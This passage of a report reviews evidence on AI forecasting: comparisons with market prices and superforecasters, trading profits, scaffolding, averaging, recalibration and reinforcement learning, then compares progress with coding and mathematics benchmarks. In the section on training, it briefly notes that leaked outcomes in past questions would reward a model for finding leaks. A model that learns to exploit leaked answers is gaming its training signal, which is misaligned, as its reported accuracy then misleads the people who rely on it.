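A fair comparison also needs a market price from the same moment as the forecast, because a forecaster with newer information can beat the price without being more skilled. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on old Polymarket questions, letting nine small open models read only Reddit posts written before the moment of the price. Searching the posts improved the Brier scores of eight models but made forecasts on entertainment questions worse. Nearly all of these questions were about whether a certain song would be number one that week, and nearly all resolved No. The models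 usually stayed close to this base rate without search, but with it they mistook fans' excitement for evidence that the song would reach number one. If a system copied the market price, its score would not reveal whether it had the same weakness.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) also used Polymarket questions but did not compare the models with prices. It tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions, with no news or market data. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes scored about 0.216. The study gives some idea of what models know unaided but does not show whether they know more than the market.

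Even the Claude models' small lead over the constant forecast is doubtful. The paper treats questions from after June 2025 as new to the models, but it lists training cut-offs of July 2025 or later for three of the four Claude models, so some outcomes may have been in the training data. Newer models also did no better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

### The Federal Reserve test

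In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The details here come from Good Judgment, an interested party. The comparison was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls against leakage. The AI was about as accurate as the market. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have "the judgment to see where the market errs".

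An AI forecaster that only matched the market would be less disappointing if nobody could beat it. In some fields, forecasts may have little room to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets on sports and film revenues were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. But superforecasters seem to have beaten the market on interest rates. In an article excerpted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the Financial Times found them 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Another excerpt, in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, says they were also ahead in 2023.

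The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI test covered only about 14 decisions. Many were probably close to settled beforehand. According to Fortune's *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (2026), a working paper found that every Fed decision since 2022 had matched the outcome considered most likely beforehand on Kalshi, a US prediction market.

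A large percentage lead can come from very small errors. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90% before converging. Because the cut happened, a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.006. Good Judgment treats this as a success for the superforecasters, although one meeting can't show whether their extra confidence was justified.

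Good Judgment's other example is a stronger test of judgment. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices could not have done this. That is plausible, but the Financial Times test didn't cover the episode because it began more than a year later.

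### What trading profits can show

A trader profits by disagreeing with the market price and being right often enough to cover the losses. Profits are therefore direct evidence of an advantage over the market, but not necessarily of better judgment. The Straits Times reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives the final sum as $1.94 million and ranks the return as the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Preseen sells AI forecasts, so the story also promotes its business.

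The size of the return says little about how accurate each forecast was. Under a standard betting rule called the Kelly criterion, ignoring fees, each bet changes a trader's capital as follows:

capital after = capital before × (trader's probability / market's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, as in Metaculus's head-to-head score. Suppose the trader correctly believes that an event has a 60% chance while the market says 50%. Under the rule, the trader stakes a fifth of the capital, which grows by 20% after a win and shrinks by 20% after a loss. The capital will typically grow by about 2% per bet. At that rate, $35 would become $1.94 million after about 540 successive bets, but only about $117 after 60.

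A moderate advantage can look extraordinary when a forecaster bets on many markets. Astral Codex Ten explains that people may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide what to bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

Speed is another advantage. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of a market on whether xAI would release Grok 4 by the end of 2025. In June, Elon Musk announced that it would come out just after 4 July, and the price jumped to at least 95%. Anyone who read the announcement in time to buy at the old price could have made money with hardly any judgment.

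A trader can also choose which questions to bet on. The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market in the large backtest, but its disagreements with the market contained useful information. A system like that might make money by betting only when it disagreed strongly with the price. Choosing those bets well takes some judgment, but it is a different skill from being more accurate than the market on every question.

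Luck alone will also explain some of the largest wins. In a fairly priced market, no betting strategy has more than about one chance in 55,000 of multiplying its stake 55,000 times, as Summer did. But the Straits Times reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. If a million people each tried such a strategy with $35, up to about 18 could succeed by luck, and newspapers would report on them rather than on the losers. Few people bet this way, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Summer's return. A list of his bets would be much better evidence than his opening and closing balances, because a steady profit over hundreds of bets is harder to get by luck than a few huge wins.

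FutureSearch's result is more modest. The Hindustan Times reported in September that the company's Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, had grown by 6% since June. The company bets where its AI disagrees with the market, but a single winning bet of $6,000 at even odds would produce the same gain. In July, one of its founders told Astral Codex Ten that the company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. These figures may cover different periods or accounts, so a full trading record would be better evidence than reported returns.

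The profits may also be temporary. The Kalshi trader told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat his return over the next seven months, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. This suggests that his AI profited largely from neglected markets.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Access to prices | What it can establish |
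|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market scores | In the prompt | Whether a system improves on the price, but not how well it would do without one |
| AIA Forecaster's live test | Market sites blocked | How accurate a system is on short-range questions without using the price directly |
| AIA Forecaster's averaged forecasts | Market sites blocked | Whether a system adds information to the price, if there was no leakage |
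| Federal Reserve test | Used by the system | Whether a system can match a strong market, but not whether it could do so independently |
| Polymarket study | None | Whether models know more than the base rate |
| Trading profits | Available to the trader | Whether a trader found mispriced contracts, if the record is long enough to rule out luck |

The evidence of copying and of profits is compatible, because most entries on ForecastBench can be worse than the market while a few systems find information that traders have missed. To separate better judgment from other advantages, researchers would need to use questions that someone else had chosen, record a system's forecast before it saw any price, and compare that forecast with the market price at the same moment. The system and the traders would need access to the same news.

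Such comparisons will become harder to interpret as AI does more of the trading. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. If he is right, prices will increasingly reflect AI forecasts, and a system that is as accurate as the market may only be matching other AIs.

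## How an AI forecaster is built and trained

A forecasting system that finds information traders have missed may use the same language model as one that only copies the market price. The scaffold around the model can make the difference. Developers can also train the model itself to forecast. Unlike adding a scaffold, this training might also improve the model's work on other tasks.

### One question, step by step

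In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America. Metaculus then asked bots in a tournament whether WorldAtlas.com, a geography website, would display the new name before 1 July. Kevin Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, later backtested his Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster on this question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes the steps of one run.

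A forecaster has to start with the resolution rule. The rule here concerns what a single website shows, so the government's own usage doesn't settle the question. Bots can lose a lot of points at this stage. In a review of its own research, Metaculus (2026) mentions bots that mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a question about whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. A news summary generated by a language model stated that strikes on the day of the truce had already settled the question as Yes. Given this summary, the forecasting model output 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

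Murphy's system keeps a short record that he calls a belief state. It contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. At each of up to ten steps, the model chooses a search or another tool, reads the result and rewrites the record.

| Step | What the system did | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Started with no information | 50% |
| 1 | Searched for the renaming and found that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time | 5% |
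| 2 | Opened a WorldAtlas page, and noted the presidential order and a new label on Google Maps | 65% |
| 3–8 | Ran more searches, which settled nothing | 65% |
| 9 | Looked up the site's mapping software and found that it used fixed images | 65% |
| 10 | Reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update, and submitted | 28% |

The question resolved No. The base rate in step 1 was a poor guide, because probably few of those earlier attempts had the backing of a president's order and Google. The model lowered its probability at the end without a new search. It combined two things it had already found, an old-fashioned page address and the fixed map images, and concluded that somebody would have to redraw the maps by hand. This looks like judgment in the ordinary sense, although Murphy picked the example because it was interesting, and a model's written reasons are an unreliable guide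 to what moved its probability.

Cassi's system, as Bastani and colleagues described it in January 2026, first writes sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves articles and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. For the WorldAtlas question, the sub-questions might cover how the site makes its maps and how quickly it adopted earlier name changes. Bridgewater's system, the AIA Forecaster, instead uses ten agents that research the question separately, each choosing its next search after reading the last results.

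Bridgewater's researchers tested this kind of adaptive search by removing it (an ablation). On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with three queries written in advance, and 0.1140 when the agents could follow up on what they found (lower is better). With a different search provider, the prewritten queries scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search. *AIA Forecaster* suggests this is partly why Karger and colleagues saw no benefit from adding news to their prompts. These are backtests, so leaked information may account for some of the gain.

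Murphy also tested whether the belief state helps. It raised the overall Brier Index by 3.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. It made no detectable difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why. He also tried a more formal method on 80 questions. He had a model rate how typical each piece of evidence would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No, then combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. The best version of this method scored 65.7 on the index, compared with 70.4 for letting the model state a new probability after each search.

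### Why averaging helps

Murphy's system ran the WorldAtlas question five times. The other four runs missed the problem with the maps, and the average forecast was 57%. Its Brier score was 0.32, worse than answering 50% and much worse than the best run's 0.08. Yet averaging still beat picking a run at random, as it does whenever the runs disagree. For any set of forecasts of one event,

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of their mean + variance of the runs

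The five forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.20, so their variance was about 0.04 and a randomly chosen run would have scored about 0.36. In the AIA Forecaster's backtest, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. The same formula implies that a typical run differed from the ten-run average by six or seven percentage points.

How far this can go depends on whether the runs make the same mistakes. Suppose each run's random error has variance v and the errors of any two runs have correlation r. The mean of K runs then has error variance

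v × (r + (1 − r)/K)

If each run is typically off by 10 percentage points, v is 0.01. Averaging five runs with unrelated errors cuts this to 0.002. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five runs cuts it only to 0.006, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.005. Bridgewater's researchers saw this pattern when their score improved sharply from one run to five but only modestly from five to fifteen.

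Developers therefore look for models whose errors differ. Cassi combined OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the version described in January. Metaculus reports that the developer of the best open-source bot in its autumn 2025 tournament added xAI's Grok partly because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. Giving one model several personalities seems to do little, judging from small experiments.

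A language model can read the reasons behind each forecast, which might help it combine forecasts better than averaging would. Bridgewater's researchers found that whether it does better depends on what the model is allowed to do.

| AIA Forecaster configuration | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| A model picks the best of ten | 0.1191 |
| A model weighs the ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
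| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, after recalibration | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters, for comparison | 0.1110 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than the plain mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor looks for points where the runs disagree, such as a base rate, and searches for the answer. Its forecast replaces the mean only when it has high confidence in the change. This improved the score by 0.0015. When Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests, it did worse than the mean, so other systems may not benefit.

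Cassi has a further step for questions with a market price. If its forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that the version with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than the version without it. This gain came from other people's judgment, as reflected in the market price, and was more than half of the 0.017 by which Cassi then trailed the superforecasters.

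### Recalibration

The AIA Forecaster's researchers noticed that language models hedge, and the system's last gains in accuracy come from a formula that corrects for this. For example, when asked whether a swimming record would stand for another month, o3 calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any one week, then lowered its final forecast to 97% to cover unknown risks. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from training on human feedback.

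Platt scaling corrects it by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by a constant a. In its simplest form,

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, but a forecast of exactly 50% does not change. A fuller version adds a constant that shifts every forecast towards Yes or No. The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3, about 1.73, a value taken from earlier theoretical work rather than fitted to the test questions. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 4.34 to 1, or 81%.

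The adjustment improves the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.035 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. It improves the average score only if events that the system rates at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. It would therefore worsen a well-calibrated forecaster's average score, and it also worsens the score of any forecast on the wrong side of 50%.

Recalibration improved the AIA Forecaster's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than averaging did, and moved it from just behind the superforecasters to just ahead. The researchers therefore recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts too, which the developers of FiveThirtyNine had not done for their crowd. The AI stayed slightly ahead even with the recalibration constant that suited the humans best. It is unclear why the starting score of 0.1140 is that of the plain mean, without the supervisor. The supervisor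 may add little once the forecasts have been recalibrated.

Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. Recalibration may help newer systems less. Cassi uses no recalibration because it finds current models broadly well calibrated, and Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

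Many bots also cap their forecasts to limit the penalty when a near-certain forecast is wrong. This is a different problem from the one Platt scaling addresses, though the two adjustments can seem like opposites. Under the logarithmic score, a bot that forecasts 98% instead of 99.9% scores about two points lower each time it is right and about 300 points higher each time it is wrong. The cap raises the bot's total score if more than about one in 160 of its near-certain forecasts is wrong, and a single misread question can push the error rate past that threshold.

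### How much the scaffold is worth

In Metaculus' first four bot tournaments, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus also tried to improve prompts automatically and found that no prompt could make a weaker model perform as well as a leading one. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered its survey were using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds became visible.

The five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question that autumn. On a yes-or-no question, this means giving the actual outcome roughly 5% to 12% more probability than the simple bot gave it. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress. The range of 5 to 11 points corresponds to about 5.5 to 12 months. These estimates may be too high,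 because bots that finish in the top five have usually had some luck. Metaculus adds that the gain comes "only on top of the right model".

Cassi's gain looks smaller on ForecastBench. On the April 2026 leaderboard, which Murphy reproduces, Cassi's system scored 67.9 on the Brier Index. GPT-5 scored 67.2 with a single prompt that included the market price, and Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, scored 67.8 with a similar prompt. Cassi's search, averaging and review therefore seem to have raised the score about as much as moving to the next leading model, although the scores' uncertainty intervals overlap and the systems answered different questions.

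When Cassi reached parity in July, the Forecasting Research Institute said the design was largely unchanged, with better gathering and synthesis of information. The institute didn't specify in its announcement which models Cassi was using by then, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Murphy's comparison with Cassi has the same problem. His system beat Cassi by 2.4 points on shared questions, but it ran on a newer model and was scored in a backtest, while Cassi had forecast live. Without the belief state, Murphy's system would have scored slightly below Cassi.

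In the autumn survey, bots that used more research sources scored higher (a correlation of 0.42). Among prize winners, bots that capped their forecasts (0.48) and bots that calculated base rates rigorously (0.38) also scored higher. Winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with seven for the others.

These correlations don't show what caused the higher scores. A careful developer may use several sources, calculate base rates and also fix bugs that lose other bots points, and the bug fixes could explain the better score. The sample was also skewed toward prize winners, who, as Metaculus notes, made up 29 of the 39 respondents. With so many habits compared, a few would correlate with success by chance. Metaculus came closer to an experiment when it ran similar bots with different search providers for three seasons, and no provider had a consistent advantage. Hours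 of development had almost no correlation with score (0.08).

### Training a model on what happened

Reinforcement learning has a model make many attempts at a task, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For forecasting, the obvious score is the Brier score, calculated once the outcome is known. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and, according to *FutureWorld* (2026), over 110,000 resolved Polymarket events. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* states that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

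Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company, trained its Foresight-32B model by a similar method called Future-as-Label. Metaculus reports that the model scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, while an untrained model about seven times larger scored 0.211. Its advantage over simple methods is less clear. In Murphy's comparison, it scored 69.3 on the Brier Index for one ForecastBench round, while repeating the market price, or using a plain base rate where there was no market, scored 70.8.

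Mantic, another forecasting company, trained an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 past questions. On Metaculus' baseline scale, where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, the training raised the model's score in a backtest from 38.6 to 45.8. If all the questions were yes-or-no, the probability it gave the actual outcome rose from about 65% to about 69%. The training brought the model level with Gemini 3 Pro. Metaculus concludes that such training has brought open models close to or level with the leading closed models of the time, but not past them.

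The model that Turtel and colleagues trained read a fixed set of information, so it never learned what to look for. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and cut its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and cost about 5% as much. The paper counts the lower score as a win, but a difference of 0.002 on so few questions is too small to show that either model is better.

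### Outcomes or prices

Outcomes are a noisy training signal. When an event with a true chance of 80% fails to happen, a model that gave it 80% gets a poor score even though its forecast was exactly right. To measure how much this noise matters, Levy trained a small model on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the model got a better reward the closer it came to the correct answer. In another, he treated the correct answer as a percentage chance, drew Yes or No at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for being close to 100 for a Yes or 0 for a No. A third version rewarded only the correct format.

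After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right. The one trained on random draws averaged about 65%, slightly below the 67.5% scored by the model that received no reward for accuracy. Levy also trained models on real outcomes, with Wikipedia as it stood at the time of each forecast, and they ended up answering 50% to every question.

Levy then used market prices as the training targets. He gave the models a short news summary for each of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket and rewarded them for coming close to the price. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Levy measured success against prices rather than outcomes, the result shows only that the model learned to imitate a market, not that it learned to forecast. When he supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than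 the small models did.

A market price is a less noisy training target than an outcome, but it can be biased. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80% and the market price is 75%. Every price the model trains on then has the same five-point error. Outcomes are unbiased, but a single outcome has a standard deviation of 40 points, and the standard error of the average falls to five points only after 64 similar events. Prices are therefore better training targets when data are scarce. But if a model earns its highest reward by matching the market, training does not reward it for finding the market's errors.

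### Why coding and mathematics give better feedback

Tests can check a model's code, and a proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof. These checks take seconds or minutes, and the same correct solution passes every time. If only one of 32 attempts at a hard problem passes, training can strengthen the reasoning behind it. This approach is less reliable for forecasts, because the one that comes closest to the outcome may just have been the luckiest of the 32.

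A model might make two attempts at a question with a true chance of 80%, answering 80% in one and 95% in the other. The event happens four times in five, and the 95% forecast then scores better, 0.0025 against 0.04 (lower is better). The fifth time, it scores worse, 0.90 against 0.64. The 80% forecast is better on average only because that one loss outweighs the four wins. The training method that Levy used, Group Relative Policy Optimization, normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. With two attempts, this makes every win and loss the same size, so training favours the 95% forecast four times in five and the model drifts towards overconfidence. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that later research showed that removing the division improves calibration. He regrets not having removed it, and thinks this weakens his results for training on outcomes.

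Forecasting feedback is also slow. A developer who tests changes on questions that take four months to resolve gets three rounds of results a year. Most developers therefore work with questions that have already resolved. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) says that most of the work behind its bot's high rankings used such questions.

When a model is trained or tested on past questions, information about the outcome can leak to it. One open model that Bridgewater's researchers tried seemed to outperform all the others until they found that 17% of its news searches had returned such information. Leakage makes a test score unreliable, but it is more dangerous in training because it would reward the model for finding leaks, which wouldn't help it with questions whose outcomes aren't yet known.

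*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids leaked answers by training on questions that are still open. Since there is no outcome to score yet, another language model grades the forecaster's reasoning. The reward is immediate, but it depends on an opinion about what good reasoning looks like.

Poor feedback is a plausible explanation for why AI was slower to reach expert level in forecasting than in coding and mathematics. Levy's mathematics experiment supports this most directly, because his versions differed only in the noise in the answers. But he used a small model, few examples and a method he now considers flawed. Work by Turtel and colleagues suggests that enough questions can overcome the noise.

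Forecasting's slower start has other explanations too. Developers may have put more money into coding because it sells, and early models had no way to read the news. Poor feedback hampers only training aimed at forecasting, which the leading systems didn't necessarily depend on. For example, the Cassi version that came second on ForecastBench in January used general-purpose commercial models. Poor feedback probably explains part of the slower start, but perhaps not the largest part.

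Metaculus suggests training one of the leading closed models specifically to forecast, which would help settle this. A large improvement would suggest that forecasting had been held back more by developers' neglect than by noisy outcomes. A small improvement would fit the feedback hypothesis, but it could also mean that the model was already close to the lowest achievable error.

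## Forecasting, coding and mathematics on one calendar

AI systems reached the level of elite human contestants in mathematics in July 2025, in coding that September, and in forecasting around July 2026. Forecasting came roughly 9 to 12 months after the other two, as one would expect if slow, noisy feedback had made it harder to train for. The size of this lag depends on which achievements count as equivalent, and it doesn't measure progress beyond human level. AI has since far surpassed people in mathematics, but in forecasting it is still about level with the best people, and it is unclear whether that is a pause or a limit.

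### Coding

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software, using 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a user's bug report, and must write a change that makes the project's tests pass. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. By late 2025, leading models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had screened. The subset is easier than the full set, and the later models could run code and correct their mistakes, so comparing the two percentages overstates how much the models themselves improved.

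In February 2026 OpenAI said that the subset no longer measured coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the subset, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could partly reflect memory.

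METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in hours instead. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In simple form the curve is

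chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.8, the model succeeds at about 81% of two-hour tasks. So a model with a 12-hour horizon can still fail almost one two-hour task in five.

METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 3.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considered longer measurements unreliable with its existing tasks.

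Those long tasks were a weak point because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, except for one possible error that the reanalysis could not test. If stronger programmers did the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short, and AI would have improved faster than the trend suggests.

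In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information and puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Astra's 40 hours takes about 9.4 doublings. The two models came out 42 months apart, so the doubling time averaged 4.5 months. This is only a rough check because METR changed its tasks during that period.

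Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI time horizons on real tasks are far shorter than METR's chart implies. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend would predict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap between its employees' tasks and METR's original ones. METR chose tasks that it could score clearly, and much office work is harder to score.

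The clearest contest result came in September 2025 at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three have five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI reported that its system solved all twelve under contest conditions. The best human team solved eleven. Google DeepMind's system solved ten, including one that no human team solved.

### Mathematics

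The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best secondary-school students six problems that require written proofs. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one short of a gold medal. In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported 35 points, the threshold for gold. Olympiad graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI arranged for former medallists to mark its own. About a tenth of the human contestants won gold and a few had full marks, so the two systems scored among the best contestants but below the top few.

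FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Epoch had corrected the benchmark in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in the tier, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. The update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so faulty problems explain little of the rise from 5%. OpenAI funded the benchmark, which is a reason to seek confirmation from tests it had no part in.

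The First Proof project ran such a test in June 2026. Ten researchers each supplied a problem that they had solved but not yet published, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. Four systems worked on the problems without human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the results. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, solved six of the ten. It used a panel of three chatbots to review ChatGPT's answers. Another system solved one of the remaining four. No system solved the other three, which tended to be further from anything in the literature.

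First Proof admitted only publicly available models. That ruled out the full version of Claude Mythos and Google's specialised mathematics system, Aletheia, so the best AI in existence might have done better. The human standard was also unusual, because the project compared each system with ten experts, each of whom had written and already solved one problem in their own field. Probably no single mathematician could have solved all ten, which came from different specialities.

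By then AI had produced new mathematics. Castelvecchi also reports that an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. A much larger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing directions and Claude proposing and developing arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

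The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it. Mint (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis, since a valid proof of a subtly different statement would not settle it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

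Anthropic went public that same week and stood to gain from a spectacular announcement. That interest matters less here than in most claims about AI because outsiders can run the checkers themselves. But the checkers' output doesn't explain the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and said that nobody yet fully understands it. No journal had published a complete human-readable account by December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies. Its rules require a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

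Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. It also reports an Anthropic proof that VP is not equal to VNP. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The leading FrontierMath score rose by more than 90 percentage points in 14 months. METR's time horizons doubled every few months. On ForecastBench, the best models' Brier score improved by about 0.016 a year. These figures are in different units, with no way to convert between them, so the small change in Brier score is not evidence that forecasting has barely improved.

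The percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard they are and how much their difficulty varies. If all the problems in a set are about equally hard, a modest gain in ability can take a model from solving almost none to solving almost all. The same gain might add only ten percentage points on a set with a wide range of difficulty. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't measure further improvement. Time horizons have no maximum, but their growth depends on how METR picks and times its tasks.

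Brier scores have a floor set by the uncertainty of events. Nobody knows how high it is, so the same drop in score could mean slow or fast progress. ForecastBench's adjusted scores were 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, which came out almost two years later. The avoidable error fell by 23% if the floor is zero, but by about half, from 0.061 to 0.031, if the floor is 0.07.

Comparing the fields by date avoids the problem of units. Someone still has to decide which achievement in one field corresponds to which in another, but at least readers can see that choice.

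### Three milestones

It is easy to define when a model outperforms the ordinary person in forecasting, where Karger and colleagues gave the public the same questions as the models. This is harder to define in coding, since most people can't program. A stricter comparison is with people who enter online programming contests. DeepMind reported in February 2022 that its AlphaCode system ranked near the middle of competitors in simulated contests. In mathematics, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, the US college entrance test, which is better than about 89% of test takers.

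| Milestone | Coding | Mathematics | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed ordinary people | February 2022: AlphaCode near the middle of online contest fields. Source: DeepMind | March 2023: GPT-4 ahead of about 89% of SAT takers. Source: OpenAI | Between July 2024 and October 2025: models overtook the public's median on ForecastBench. Source: Karger and colleagues; Bastani and colleagues |
| Matched elite contestants | September 2025: ICPC world finals. Source: OpenAI and Google DeepMind | July 2025: gold-medal score at the olympiad. Source: Google DeepMind and OpenAI | July 2026: parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Source: Forecasting Research Institute |
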